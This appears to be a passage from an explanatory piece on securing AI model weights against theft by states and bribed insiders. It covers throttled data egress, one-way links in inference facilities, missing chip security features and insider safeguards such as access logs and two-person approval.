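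The most direct protection is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at a billion bits per second, but about 93 days at a million bits per second. At the slower speed, a thief who had got past every other defence would have to stay unnoticed for three months or carry a drive out past guards and searches. The slow connection might also make it impractical for the developer to train models across several sites.

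A developer also has to let customers use its models, so it cannot cut every connection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities for running models, divided into sections joined by one-way data links. Customers could still distil the model from its answers but could not download the weights.

Prevention is the better protection against a state, but the strongest defences are not ready. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make the highest level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029, and they say that current AI chips still lack some of the security features it needs. Until then, several generations of models will have weaker defences. The team also doubts that private companies can vet their own staff well enough without government help, so a bribed employee may remain a danger even in a well-built facility. Better access logs and two-person approval would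 make theft by an employee harder and raise the chance that the FBI could arrest the employee before they leave the country.
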